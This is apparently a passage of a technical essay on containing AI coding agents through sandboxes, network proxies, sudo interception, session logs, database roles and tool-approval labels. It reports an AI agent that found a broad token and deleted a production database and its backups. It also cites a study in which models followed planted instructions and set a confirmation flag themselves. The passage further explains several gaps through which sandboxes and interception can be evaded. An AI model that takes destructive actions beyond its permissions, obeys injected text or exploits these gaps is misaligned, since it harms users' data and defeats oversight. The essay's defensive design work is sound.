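According to OpenAI, Codex's proxy is off by default and does nothing unless the user has also given commands network access. Commands with network access but no proxy can connect to any address. With the proxy on, they can reach only the domains the user has allowed. A rule for `example.com` matches that host alone, and `*.example.com` matches its subdomains. If an allow rule and a deny rule both match, the connection fails.

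The proxy works only if programs can't bypass it. Wiesen's first Windows version used environment variables to direct traffic to a dead address. Many tools obey these variables, but any program can ignore them and open a connection itself, so Wiesen considered this protection "only advisory". The current version runs commands under separate Windows accounts, and the firewall blocks one of these accounts from the network. On Linux, Codex runs the command in a separate network that can reach the outside only through the proxy.

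Codex also restricts Unix sockets, which connect programs on the same machine. A program in the sandbox could use one to reach a program outside it, such as a local database server or container manager, which carries out requests with its own permissions rather than the sender's. The proxy allows only the Unix sockets that the user has listed.

OpenAI applies similar rules to its own employees. Its published configuration makes the proxy allow the company's domains, block the text-sharing site pastebin.com and require approval for unfamiliar domains. It also prevents employees from choosing the mode without a sandbox.

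The proxy checks the destination but not what the program sends there, so a rule that allows a code-hosting site allows uploads to anybody's account on it. An attacker who controls a domain's address records may also be able to change them between the proxy's check and the connection, which is known as DNS rebinding. OpenAI says Codex reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

By default, the proxy blocks private network addresses even when the domain is on the list. Company databases usually have private addresses, so the shop's developer would have to allow the exact address. psql also has no built-in support for this kind of proxy and would need extra software to connect. A busy developer may well run psql outside the sandbox instead.

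### Programs that start outside the sandbox

Codex applies its sandbox restrictions when a program starts and cannot add them later, so a program that starts outside the sandbox stays outside until it exits. When a user or a reviewer model approves an escalation to run `psql shop` outside the sandbox, the approval covers one launch, but everything the agent then types into psql runs without local restrictions. This includes psql's command for opening a shell on the developer's machine and any program the agent starts from that shell.

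The safest commands to allow outside the sandbox are therefore ones that finish without reading input. For example, OpenAI's configuration for its employees lets Codex run `kubectl get`, `kubectl describe` and `kubectl logs` outside the sandbox without approval. These commands display information about software running on a cluster of machines and don't take instructions while they run. The rule leaves out `kubectl exec`, which can open a shell in a running container.

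When an agent uses a tool such as `send_to_terminal` to type commands into a terminal the user opened, those commands are probably unsandboxed too, for the same reason. Microsoft lets users of Visual Studio Code turn on the sandbox partway through a Copilot session. A shell that the agent opened before then would presumably remain unsandboxed, so it makes sense to close that shell and start another.

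A sandboxed program also stays sandboxed for as long as it runs. If the agent has spent ten minutes loading data into a Python prompt and then needs to save a file outside the workspace, nobody can lift the restriction for that one write. The agent has to save the file in the workspace and have someone copy it, or start a second Python prompt outside the sandbox and load the data again. This gives developers a reason to start long sessions outside the sandbox, where each approval leaves the most activity unchecked.

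OpenAI warns that Codex's Linux sandbox may fail to start inside a Docker container, because the container can block features the sandbox needs. In that case, OpenAI recommends configuring the container to provide the isolation and turning off the sandbox inside it. A malicious project could then send out anything it can read in the container, including Codex's login credentials. But the container still limits what any later input can do, since programs inside it can't reach the rest of the machine, except for parts that somebody has shared with them.

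### Commands that run on another machine

Suppose the developer takes more care and runs psql in a sandbox that allows only one network connection, to the shop's database server. The agent sends the count and then the deletion:

```
SELECT count(*) FROM orders WHERE placed_on < '2020-01-01';
DELETE FROM orders WHERE placed_on < '2020-01-01';
```

The kernel checked the connection when psql opened it, and each statement is now data that psql sends over it. In PostgreSQL's basic message format, a query is a one-byte label, a four-byte length, the text and a closing zero byte. The count takes 65 bytes and the deletion takes 56. In both cases, the same process makes a system call to send data over the same connection, so *A* permits either both or neither.

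The kernel could distinguish the two only by reading PostgreSQL's messages, which psql often encrypts before the kernel receives them. The deletion happens in the server's process on another machine, where the sandbox has no effect. After `COMMIT`, the shop has lost 4,120 orders even though no operation on the developer's computer broke a sandbox rule.

SSH has the same limitation. The local kernel sees encrypted data going to a permitted host, while the remote machine runs the commands. The sandbox still has some value in both cases. It stops psql from saving query results outside the workspace or sending them to a different server, and it restricts any local shell the agent opens from psql. But the server has to limit deletions, for instance through the database account's permissions.

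### Checking each program that a shell starts

An approval control can check the programs a shell starts without reading everything the agent types. Much of what people type into a shell starts other programs, and for each one the shell makes a system call, usually `execve`, with the program's path and arguments. Software that intercepts this call can apply a policy before the new program runs. An input such as `rm -r build` then gets the same check as a launch command, even though the agent typed it into a shell that was already open.

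Interception also avoids much of the difficulty of parsing shell commands. By the time the shell calls `execve`, it has filled in the variables, expanded the wildcards and split up the compound commands, so the policy receives the actual list of arguments. If a loop runs `rm` on five files one at a time, the policy receives five separate requests.

sudo has had this feature, called intercept mode, since version 1.9.8. In this mode, according to Arch Linux's *SUDOERS(5)*, a copy of sudo's official manual, sudo checks each program that a root shell starts against its rules, allows or denies it, and logs the result. An administrator has to turn the feature on, and can limit it to one program. The sudo project's *Sudo 1.9.8* (2021) shows how to do this for the shell bash.

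Suppose an administrator lets a developer open bash as root and run only two other programs from it, `systemctl restart nginx`, which restarts a web server, and `tail`, which prints the end of a file:

```
Defaults!/usr/bin/bash intercept
dev ALL = (root) /usr/bin/bash, /usr/bin/tail, \
                 /usr/bin/systemctl restart nginx
```

If an agent then types into that root shell, sudo checks some inputs and misses others:

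| Input to the root shell | What bash does | Result of sudo's check |
|---|---|---|
| `systemctl restart nginx` | Starts `systemctl` | Allowed |
| `rm -r /srv/shop/cache` | Tries to start `rm` | Denied |
| `python3` | Tries to start Python | Denied |
| `cd /srv/shop` | Changes its own directory | No check |
| `echo closed > /srv/shop/status` | Overwrites the file itself | No check |

The last two inputs use commands built into bash, so no new program starts. According to the manual, intercept mode can't catch built-in commands or stop a shell from reading or writing sensitive files. This gap is serious for a root shell, because root can overwrite almost any file on the machine. Intercept mode should catch many honest mistakes, since people and agents usually delete files with `rm`, but it offers less protection against planted instructions.

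The example lists the programs the developer may run. A list of forbidden programs would be weaker, because sudo identifies programs by their paths and a user with broad access can copy a forbidden program to a different path. The manual calls such exclusions "advisory at best".

sudo normally applies its rules without asking anyone, but an option called `intercept_authenticate` can bring a person back into the session. By default, sudo remembers a password for five minutes. With this option, a command typed into an intercepted shell after that time requires the password again. An agent that doesn't know the password would have to wait for the user, though the user's answer would also cover the next few minutes of commands.

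#### How sudo intercepts a program

sudo can intercept programs in two ways. One replaces the standard library functions that start programs with versions that check with sudo first. It works on many operating systems, but not for programs that carry their own copies of those functions. The other, which the sudo project's *Sudo 1.9.11* (2022) introduced for Linux, uses seccomp and the system's debugging interface to stop the process at `execve` itself.

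A process might change a program's arguments after the check but before the program starts. Since version 1.9.12, the Linux method has guarded against this by comparing the new program with the approved request before letting it run, and killing it if they differ. The library method has no such protection. According to the manual, the Linux method doesn't yet intercept `execveat`, a less common system call for starting programs.

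Interception can also break programs. In the sudo project's 2021 test, `vipw`, a tool for editing the file of user accounts, failed with intercept mode on. Debuggers, a common reason for giving an agent an interactive session, don't work with the Linux method because both need the same debugging interface.

A stricter setting, `noexec`, stops a program from starting any others. It suits programs that don't need to start others, such as a text viewer. Under `noexec`, a database client could still send SQL but couldn't open a local shell.

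#### What interception cannot see

At a Python prompt, `os.remove("orders.csv")` deletes a file without starting a program. Python makes the system call itself, so interception, which checks only new programs, misses the deletion. Interception can check Git or a shell if Python runs one, but much Python code never starts another program. A sandbox covers the deletion because it also checks file operations.

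The shop's `DELETE` gets past both. psql doesn't start another local program to send it, and the database server runs it in an existing process on another machine. Interception on the developer's computer would catch only the launch of psql and any local shell opened from it.

### Interception in Codex

Codex has an experimental feature that intercepts programs using a modified shell. OpenAI first modified bash and later kept only a modified copy of zsh, the default shell on macOS. When this shell is about to start a program, it instead runs a wrapper that sends the program's path, arguments and working directory to Codex. OpenAI's *codex-shell-escalation* lists three replies Codex can send. `Run` starts the program inside the sandbox, `Escalate` starts it outside, and `Deny` makes the wrapper print an error and exit.

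In principle, this could close the gap that Chen and colleagues found when they typed deletion commands into an open shell. Each `rm` would produce a request that Codex could check against its command rules. In one of OpenAI's existing tests, the user declines a single `rm` that the shell was about to run. But when Codex's developers introduced the feature, it applied to the tool that runs one command at a time, not the one that keeps programs open for input.

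Bolin, in *refactor: prepare unified exec for zsh-fork backend* (March 2026), began extending interception to open sessions. He made Codex cancel any pending approval requests when a session closes and kill any program from that session already running outside the sandbox. This usefully keeps an escalation from outlasting the session that requested it. OpenAI later added a setting that combines interception with interactive sessions, but labelled it "under-development" and required two other experimental settings to be on.

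The method works only if commands go through the modified shell. OpenAI found that if a session opens a different shell, Codex may never receive the requests. The commands then stay in the original sandbox and fail if they need more access. This is much safer than when sudo's interception misses a program, because a root shell under sudo has no such limits unless the administrator adds them.

In an early version of this integration, Codex rebuilt the command before passing it to the modified shell and could lose the sandbox, giving commands broader file access than intended. Bolin's *fix: enforce sandbox envelope for zsh fork execution* made the shell use the sandboxed command that Codex had already prepared.

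Codex approvals could originally record that a command should run again with more access, but not which restrictions should still apply. According to *permissions: make profiles represent enforcement* (Bolin, 2026) and the earlier changes listed with it, an approval can now specify no sandbox, the conversation's usual sandbox, or a particular set of permissions. With the last option, an approval could give psql network access while still preventing psql and any shell opened from it from writing outside the workspace.

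Even so, interception can recreate the original problem in a program started from the modified shell. If the agent types `psql shop` into that shell and Codex replies `Escalate`, psql starts outside the sandbox. Codex has checked another launch command, but it still doesn't check the six inputs the agent then types into psql.

### Session logs

sudo can also record what happens in a root shell. With `log_input` and `log_output` on, it runs the command in a pseudo-terminal and saves the keystrokes and the screen output before passing them on. It saves `echo closed > /srv/shop/status`, which intercept mode would miss, along with any Python or SQL that the agent types. But it doesn't apply a rule to the text. By the time anyone reads the log, the file has changed.

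A separate option, `log_subcmds`, adds a log entry each time the shell starts a program. It uses the same mechanism as intercept mode and misses the same things, so these entries and the session recording complement each other. If both are on, each entry includes its position in the recording, and an administrator can replay the session from that point.

Logs are of limited use for stopping an agent partway through a task. sudo normally holds some of the recording in memory, so an administrator can't reliably watch it live, although a setting turns this buffering off. A root shell can also delete logs stored on the same machine, so it is safer to send them to another server. If the connection to that server fails, sudo ends the session by default.

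The recordings need protection too, because they are unencrypted and can include passwords that never appeared on the screen. sudo can replace these passwords with asterisks, but it finds them by looking for a prompt that resembles "Password:", so it may miss a password if the prompt is worded differently.

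## Limiting what the program is allowed to do

A sandbox on the developer's machine treats the shop's count query and its `DELETE` the same way, because both are data sent over a permitted connection. The database server checks each statement against the privileges of the account that psql logged in with. If that account can only read orders, the server refuses the `DELETE` even if no person or reviewer model looked at it first.

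### A database account that can only read

PostgreSQL calls its accounts roles. An administrator could create one for the agent and let it read a single table:

```
CREATE ROLE shop_reader LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO shop_reader;
```

When the agent starts psql as `shop_reader`, it can display the table and count the old orders, but its `DELETE` fails with "permission denied for table orders". The error also aborts the open transaction, so when the agent sends `COMMIT`, the server rolls back instead.

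With this role, the developer can approve launching psql without predicting what the agent will type. But the role applies only inside the database, so if the agent uses psql to open a shell on the developer's computer, the developer needs a local sandbox to restrict that shell.

A read-only role can still leak data. According to PostgreSQL, the `SELECT` privilege also allows `COPY TO`, which exports a table's contents. PostgreSQL's *Predefined Roles* describes `pg_read_all_data`, a ready-made role that can read every table. Using it saves the administrator work, but an agent that needs only order dates could also read customers' addresses. Three other ready-made roles can read files, write files or run programs on the database server. PostgreSQL warns that they bypass the database's permission checks and could lead to full administrator access, so an agent's role should have none of them.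 It shouldn't own the tables either, because owners can always restore any privilege they have given up.

If the developer wants the old orders deleted, an administrator can grant `DELETE` on the table from another connection while psql is open. The server applies the change to the agent's next statement, whereas Codex can't change a program's sandbox after launch. The administrator can revoke the privilege once the agent finishes.

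That grant would cover every row in `orders`, including this year's. A row-level policy can narrow it:

```
CREATE POLICY old_orders ON orders FOR DELETE
    TO shop_reader USING (placed_on < '2020-01-01');
```

With row-level security on for the table, even a `DELETE` without a `WHERE` clause would remove only the old orders. But PostgreSQL then hides all the table's rows from an ordinary role that has no policy, so the administrator also has to write policies for reading and for the shop's other accounts.

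### Read-only settings

PostgreSQL also has a read-only setting, which is easy to confuse with a read-only role. When `default_transaction_read_only` is on, PostgreSQL blocks new transactions from inserting, updating or deleting rows in ordinary tables, and from running commands such as `DROP` and `TRUNCATE`. But a session can override the default with another SQL command, as PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* explains. An agent whose command is blocked may well turn the setting off to continue its task.

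In *BEGIN WORK READ ONLY;* (2006), a thread on PostgreSQL's mailing list, Michael Fuhr recommended the `default_transaction_read_only` setting for preventing "oops" mistakes but called privileges more secure. The postgresqlco.nf guide *default_transaction_read_only* likewise describes it as "not really a security setting". Fuhr's concern about privileges was that somebody had to remember to set them on every table. The `pg_read_all_data` role has since removed much of that work.

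A standby server is much stricter. It keeps a continuously updated copy of the main database and accepts no changes to the data from its users, whatever their privileges, and a session can't switch this off. A standby is a good choice for an agent that only answers questions about orders, provided the developer gives the agent no login for the main server.

### Narrower and shorter-lived credentials

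A database role limits only what the agent does with that role's login. If the agent finds a more powerful credential on the same machine, it can use that instead.

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS's customers lost reservations, and some could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars.

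Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, described the incident in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and decided that deletion was a reasonable step. It found a long-lived token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the user's Railway account, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote in a post copied on Readwise that the company had created the token for routine work on web domains and didn't know it could delete production storage.

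The agent used `curl`, a command that sends a web request and exits, rather than typing into a running program. The command contained the whole request, so an approval prompt could have shown the developer the operation, `volumeDelete`. But the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits and didn't mention production. A read-only PostgreSQL role would not have helped, because the agent deleted the database's disk without using SQL.

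Crane wrote that the newest backup he could recover was three months old. Railway later restored all the data from its own copies. It also changed its programming interface so that users have 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, as they already did in its web dashboard. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) confirms that the incident prompted this change. Railway now delays the deletion of backups too. This makes a similar mistake easier to repair if somebody notices it within 48 hours. Abdelwahab's only promise about the breadth of the token was that Railway would reconsider how it presents the choices.

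A narrower token would have prevented the deletion. Railway already offered tokens limited to one project, or to one environment within it, such as the staging copy developers use for testing. A short-lived token might also have prevented it by expiring before the agent found it. Railway's own server for AI tools issues short-lived tokens after the user logs in through a browser, and doesn't leave any on disk. The server has a fixed set of tools, but an agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to call, so Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

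*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for scientists who run agents on shared computers. The system creates a new token for the job scheduler each time a user starts a session, and every job the agent submits carries that user's identity. This helps the facility trace an agent's actions, but the agent can still submit any job that the user could.

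Password expiry also doesn't end a psql session that the agent already has open, because PostgreSQL checks the expiry date only at login. To end the agent's access on time, an administrator has to close the session or revoke the role's privileges.

The shop could copy Railway's delayed deletion inside its own database by adding a `deleted_at` column to `orders` and letting the agent update only that column. The agent would mark 4,120 orders as deleted, the shop's software would stop showing them, and a scheduled job would remove them a month later. Until then, anyone with the right privileges could restore the orders by clearing the column.

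### A copy in place of production

The developer can also point the agent at a copy of the database. If the agent runs a wrong `DELETE` there, the developer only has to make another copy. The agent can use psql with full privileges, open transactions and repair its own mistakes. The copy still needs a separate login, and preferably a separate machine, so that the agent has no route from it to the production server.

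An agent can leak real customers' details from a copy as easily as from the original, so the shop should replace the names and addresses before giving the agent the copy.

Deleting old orders from a copy of the database leaves them in production until somebody repeats the deletion there. The agent can work out the statements on the copy and save them in a file for the developer to read and run against production. The developer then reviews one script instead of a series of inputs, though the number of rows may have changed since the copy was made.

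### Specific sudo commands

Suppose an agent needs to restart a web server, which requires administrator rights. If it opens a root shell, it can type anything there. An administrator can instead write a sudo rule for that one command:

```
agent ALL = (root) NOPASSWD: /usr/bin/systemctl restart nginx
```

The account `agent` can now restart the server as root, and sudo refuses its other requests, including one to open a shell. `systemctl` exits when it finishes, so there is no root program left for the agent to type into. `NOPASSWD` lets the agent run this command without a password, which is reasonable for a rule this narrow. The rule names a separate account because a developer's own account often has permission to run every command through sudo, and adding a narrow rule would not remove that permission.

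sudo applies the rule even if the agent types the command into a shell that is already open. A harness's launch rules may not apply there. In Docker's *Permissions*, a guide to Docker's agent software, a user can block every shell command that starts with `sudo`, and an agent's own configuration can't make an exception for a command such as `sudo apt update`. But these patterns apply to the agent's tool calls. Docker warns that its software enforces them on the user's side and that they are not a security boundary.

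### One statement per call

All these measures reduce the harm that a missed input can do. Replacing the agent's open session with a tool that accepts one complete SQL statement at a time can also reduce the number of missed inputs. Each statement is then an argument of a tool call, so the harness can check the statement before it runs.

Cortex Code is a coding agent from Snowflake, a company that sells a cloud database. Under its default settings, an approval for SQL applies to the exact statement the user saw, according to Snowflake's *Permission modes*. If the agent changes the target or an argument, it has to ask again. Users may also have to approve calls to stored procedures (programs kept in the database) more than once, even after choosing "Always allow", because the agent can't always determine what a procedure does.

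Cortex Code also has an optional Auto mode, which was still in preview in Snowflake's documentation. It sorts actions before deciding whether to ask:

1. Read-only SQL, such as `SELECT`, `SHOW` and `DESCRIBE`, runs without a prompt.
2. A reviewer model compares any other statement with the user's requests and the agent's earlier actions, and the user gets a prompt if the statement looks risky or doesn't match them.
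3. If the reviewer fails or takes too long, the user gets the ordinary prompt.

The database also checks the role's access rights on every query, so an approval can't give the agent a privilege that its role lacks. This matters because, according to Snowflake, Auto mode "isn't a security boundary" and the reviewer can make mistakes. The desktop and command-line versions also run local Python code without a sandbox by default. If the agent runs a script that connects to the database on its own, the harness may be able to check only the command that starts the script, but the role still limits each query.

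The Bypass Approvals setting turns off the prompts for SQL in every chat in every project on the machine. A developer who turns it on for an experiment therefore also removes the prompts from any chat connected to production.

### Sorting reads from writes

The simplest way to sort SQL is by its first word. `SELECT` usually means a read, and `INSERT`, `UPDATE` and `DELETE` mean writes. In PostgreSQL, this often works, but not always:

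| Statement | What its first word suggests | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT count(*) FROM orders` | A read | Counts the orders |
| `SELECT archive_orders()` | A read | Runs a function, which may move or delete orders |
| `WITH old AS (DELETE FROM orders RETURNING *) SELECT count(*) FROM old` | Unclear | Deletes every order and counts them |
| `EXPLAIN DELETE FROM orders` | A read | Displays a plan without deleting anything |
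| `EXPLAIN ANALYZE DELETE FROM orders` | A read | Deletes every order and reports how long it took |

A harness that parses the whole statement will find the `DELETE` in the last three rows, and can include a rule that `EXPLAIN` executes it only when used with `ANALYZE`. It can't find a `DELETE` inside `archive_orders()`, because the function's code is in the database, not the statement.

The harness could look up the function's label. PostgreSQL labels each function as volatile, stable or immutable, and only volatile functions are supposed to change data. But volatile is the default, so many harmless functions have that label too. The other labels don't guarantee that a function leaves data unchanged, since a function labelled stable can call a volatile one.

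The function may also get around a read-only role. It normally runs with the privileges of the role that calls it, so a deletion attempted by `shop_reader` fails. But its author can make it run with its owner's privileges, and then the deletion succeeds if the owner is allowed to delete orders. A read-only transaction would still stop it. It therefore makes sense for a SQL tool to use both controls, by logging in with a read-only role and wrapping each supposed read in a read-only transaction. Because the tool opens the transaction and accepts only one statement, the agent can't first send another statement to turn off the read-only setting.

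Snowflake doesn't explain how Cortex Code treats a `SELECT` that calls a function. Such a query is probably less likely to change data in Snowflake than in PostgreSQL, because Snowflake code that changes data is usually in stored procedures, which are run with a separate command, `CALL`.

A third category helps with statements the harness can't classify. Docker's agent software labels calls as safe, destructive or unknown. Its "balanced" mode asks the user about unknown calls, while its "restricted" mode, meant for unattended work, refuses them. A SQL tool could treat unfamiliar functions the same way.

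### Who labels the tools

Harnesses also need to sort tools that other people have written. Many agents connect to these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which a program called a server offers tools to the agent. A server's author can label a tool as read-only or destructive. According to the Model Context Protocol project (2026), the harness should assume that an unlabelled tool can change things and may be destructive.

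A server can label a tool read-only and still use it to delete files, so the standard requires the harness to distrust the labels unless it trusts the server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a harness could use a label it can't trust. The project settled on calling the labels hints and letting each harness decide how much weight to give them. A company can reasonably rely on labels from servers it runs itself, but a "read-only" label from a stranger's server is a poor reason to skip an approval prompt.

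Many servers don't label their tools. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found that 58.8% of 2,766 tools from a random sample of servers had no labels. Most servers labelled either all their tools or none.

Harnesses often ignore the labels that do exist. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, read the source code of 41 open-source applications and software kits that connect to such tools. By default, 32 had no approval step for an ordinary tool call. In 39 of the 41, marking a tool as destructive did not affect whether the user was asked for approval, though one of these, Visual Studio Code, skips the prompt for tools marked read-only. Codex takes both labels into account, and OpenAI says Codex always asks about a tool marked destructive, even if the tool is also marked read-only.

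Yao and colleagues paired destructive tools with the 25 applications in their sample and found that 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval. This would fall to 5.4% if every application required approval unless a tool's label marked it as safe. Users would also see many more prompts, because they would have to approve harmless tools in 82.6% of pairs, up from 32.5%. These percentages don't reflect how often people use each combination, and they exclude destructive tools that the researchers' search program missed.

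Some servers require the agent to set `confirm=true` before a deletion. The model can set this flag itself, so it is not a human approval. In one test, Yao and colleagues planted instructions that told models to delete an extra note but didn't mention the flag. The models tried to delete the note 169 times and succeeded in 127 of those attempts by supplying the flag themselves.

A label also covers the whole tool. If one tool accepts any SQL statement, its author has to label it destructive, and a harness that follows the label will ask for approval even when a statement only counts rows. The author could instead offer one tool for queries and another for changes, and have the query tool log in as `shop_reader`. The server would then enforce the read-only label through the role's privileges. The standard labels still leave out much that a reviewer would want to know. *When Tool Calls Succeed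 but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) notes that shared tool interfaces usually don't show whether someone can reverse an action or hold it back until the rest of the task is complete.

### The psql session under each design

A statement tool doesn't have to open a new connection for every call. It can keep one open and still check each statement, which preserves the transaction in the shop's session. The two designs then work as follows:

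| Input | Read-only role | Statement checks, with a role that can delete |
|---|---|---|
| `psql shop`, or the tool's connection | Connects, after launch approval | Prompt |
| `\d orders` | Displays the table | Runs |
| `SELECT count(*) …` | Reports 4,120 | Runs |
| `BEGIN` | Opens a transaction | Runs |
| `DELETE …` | The server refuses | Prompt |
| `COMMIT` | The server rolls back | Prompt |
| `\q` | Quits | Runs |

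Statement checks produce three prompts, compared with seven when the developer approves every input. The last prompt, for `COMMIT`, comes after the server has reported 4,120 deletions, so the developer can still cancel them. The tool could skip this prompt if the transaction contained only reads. It should prompt for `DELETE` every time, in case no transaction is open.

The read-only role blocks the deletion without a prompt, even if the harness misclassifies the statement. But it also keeps the agent from doing what the developer originally asked for. The two designs work well together, with the read-only role as the normal login and a second role, available only through the checked tool, for approved changes.

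### What the agent gives up

If a tool keeps a connection open, the effect of a command can again depend partly on earlier inputs. In PostgreSQL, an earlier command can change which schema, or group of tables, the session searches first. The same complete statement, `DELETE FROM orders`, might then remove rows from a test table or from the live one. A tool that opens a new connection for each call avoids this, but it loses temporary tables and open transactions between calls.

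The agent can recover some of what a transaction offers by putting the check and the deletion into one statement:

```
DO $$
DECLARE n bigint;
BEGIN
  DELETE FROM orders WHERE placed_on < '2020-01-01';
  GET DIAGNOSTICS n = ROW_COUNT;
  IF n <> 4120 THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'deleted % rows, expected 4120', n;
  END IF;
END $$;
```

If the number of deleted rows isn't 4,120, the exception cancels the deletion. The developer can read the condition before approving it, but has to understand more SQL than in the original session. The agent also has to decide in advance which results are acceptable.

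Using separate calls would hinder debugging more, because a debugger pauses a program partway through so that the agent can inspect its variables and choose the next step. With separate calls, the agent would have to restart the program each time and list its debugging commands beforehand. Working at a Python prompt would be similarly harder, since the agent would have to reload its data for every call or save it to disk between calls.

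Input to a full-screen program doesn't divide into statements. In a text editor, the effect of a key depends on the cursor's position and the current mode. Agents can often avoid these programs by editing files with a dedicated tool, or by listing running processes with a command that prints them once instead of a monitor that keeps updating. An installer that works only through full-screen menus still needs someone to press the keys.

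The designs also take time to set up and maintain, because someone has to create the roles, issue the credentials and keep the copies current. A developer in a hurry can give the agent a personal login instead. According to Abdelwahab, the easiest way to create a token at Railway produced one with more access than the work required.
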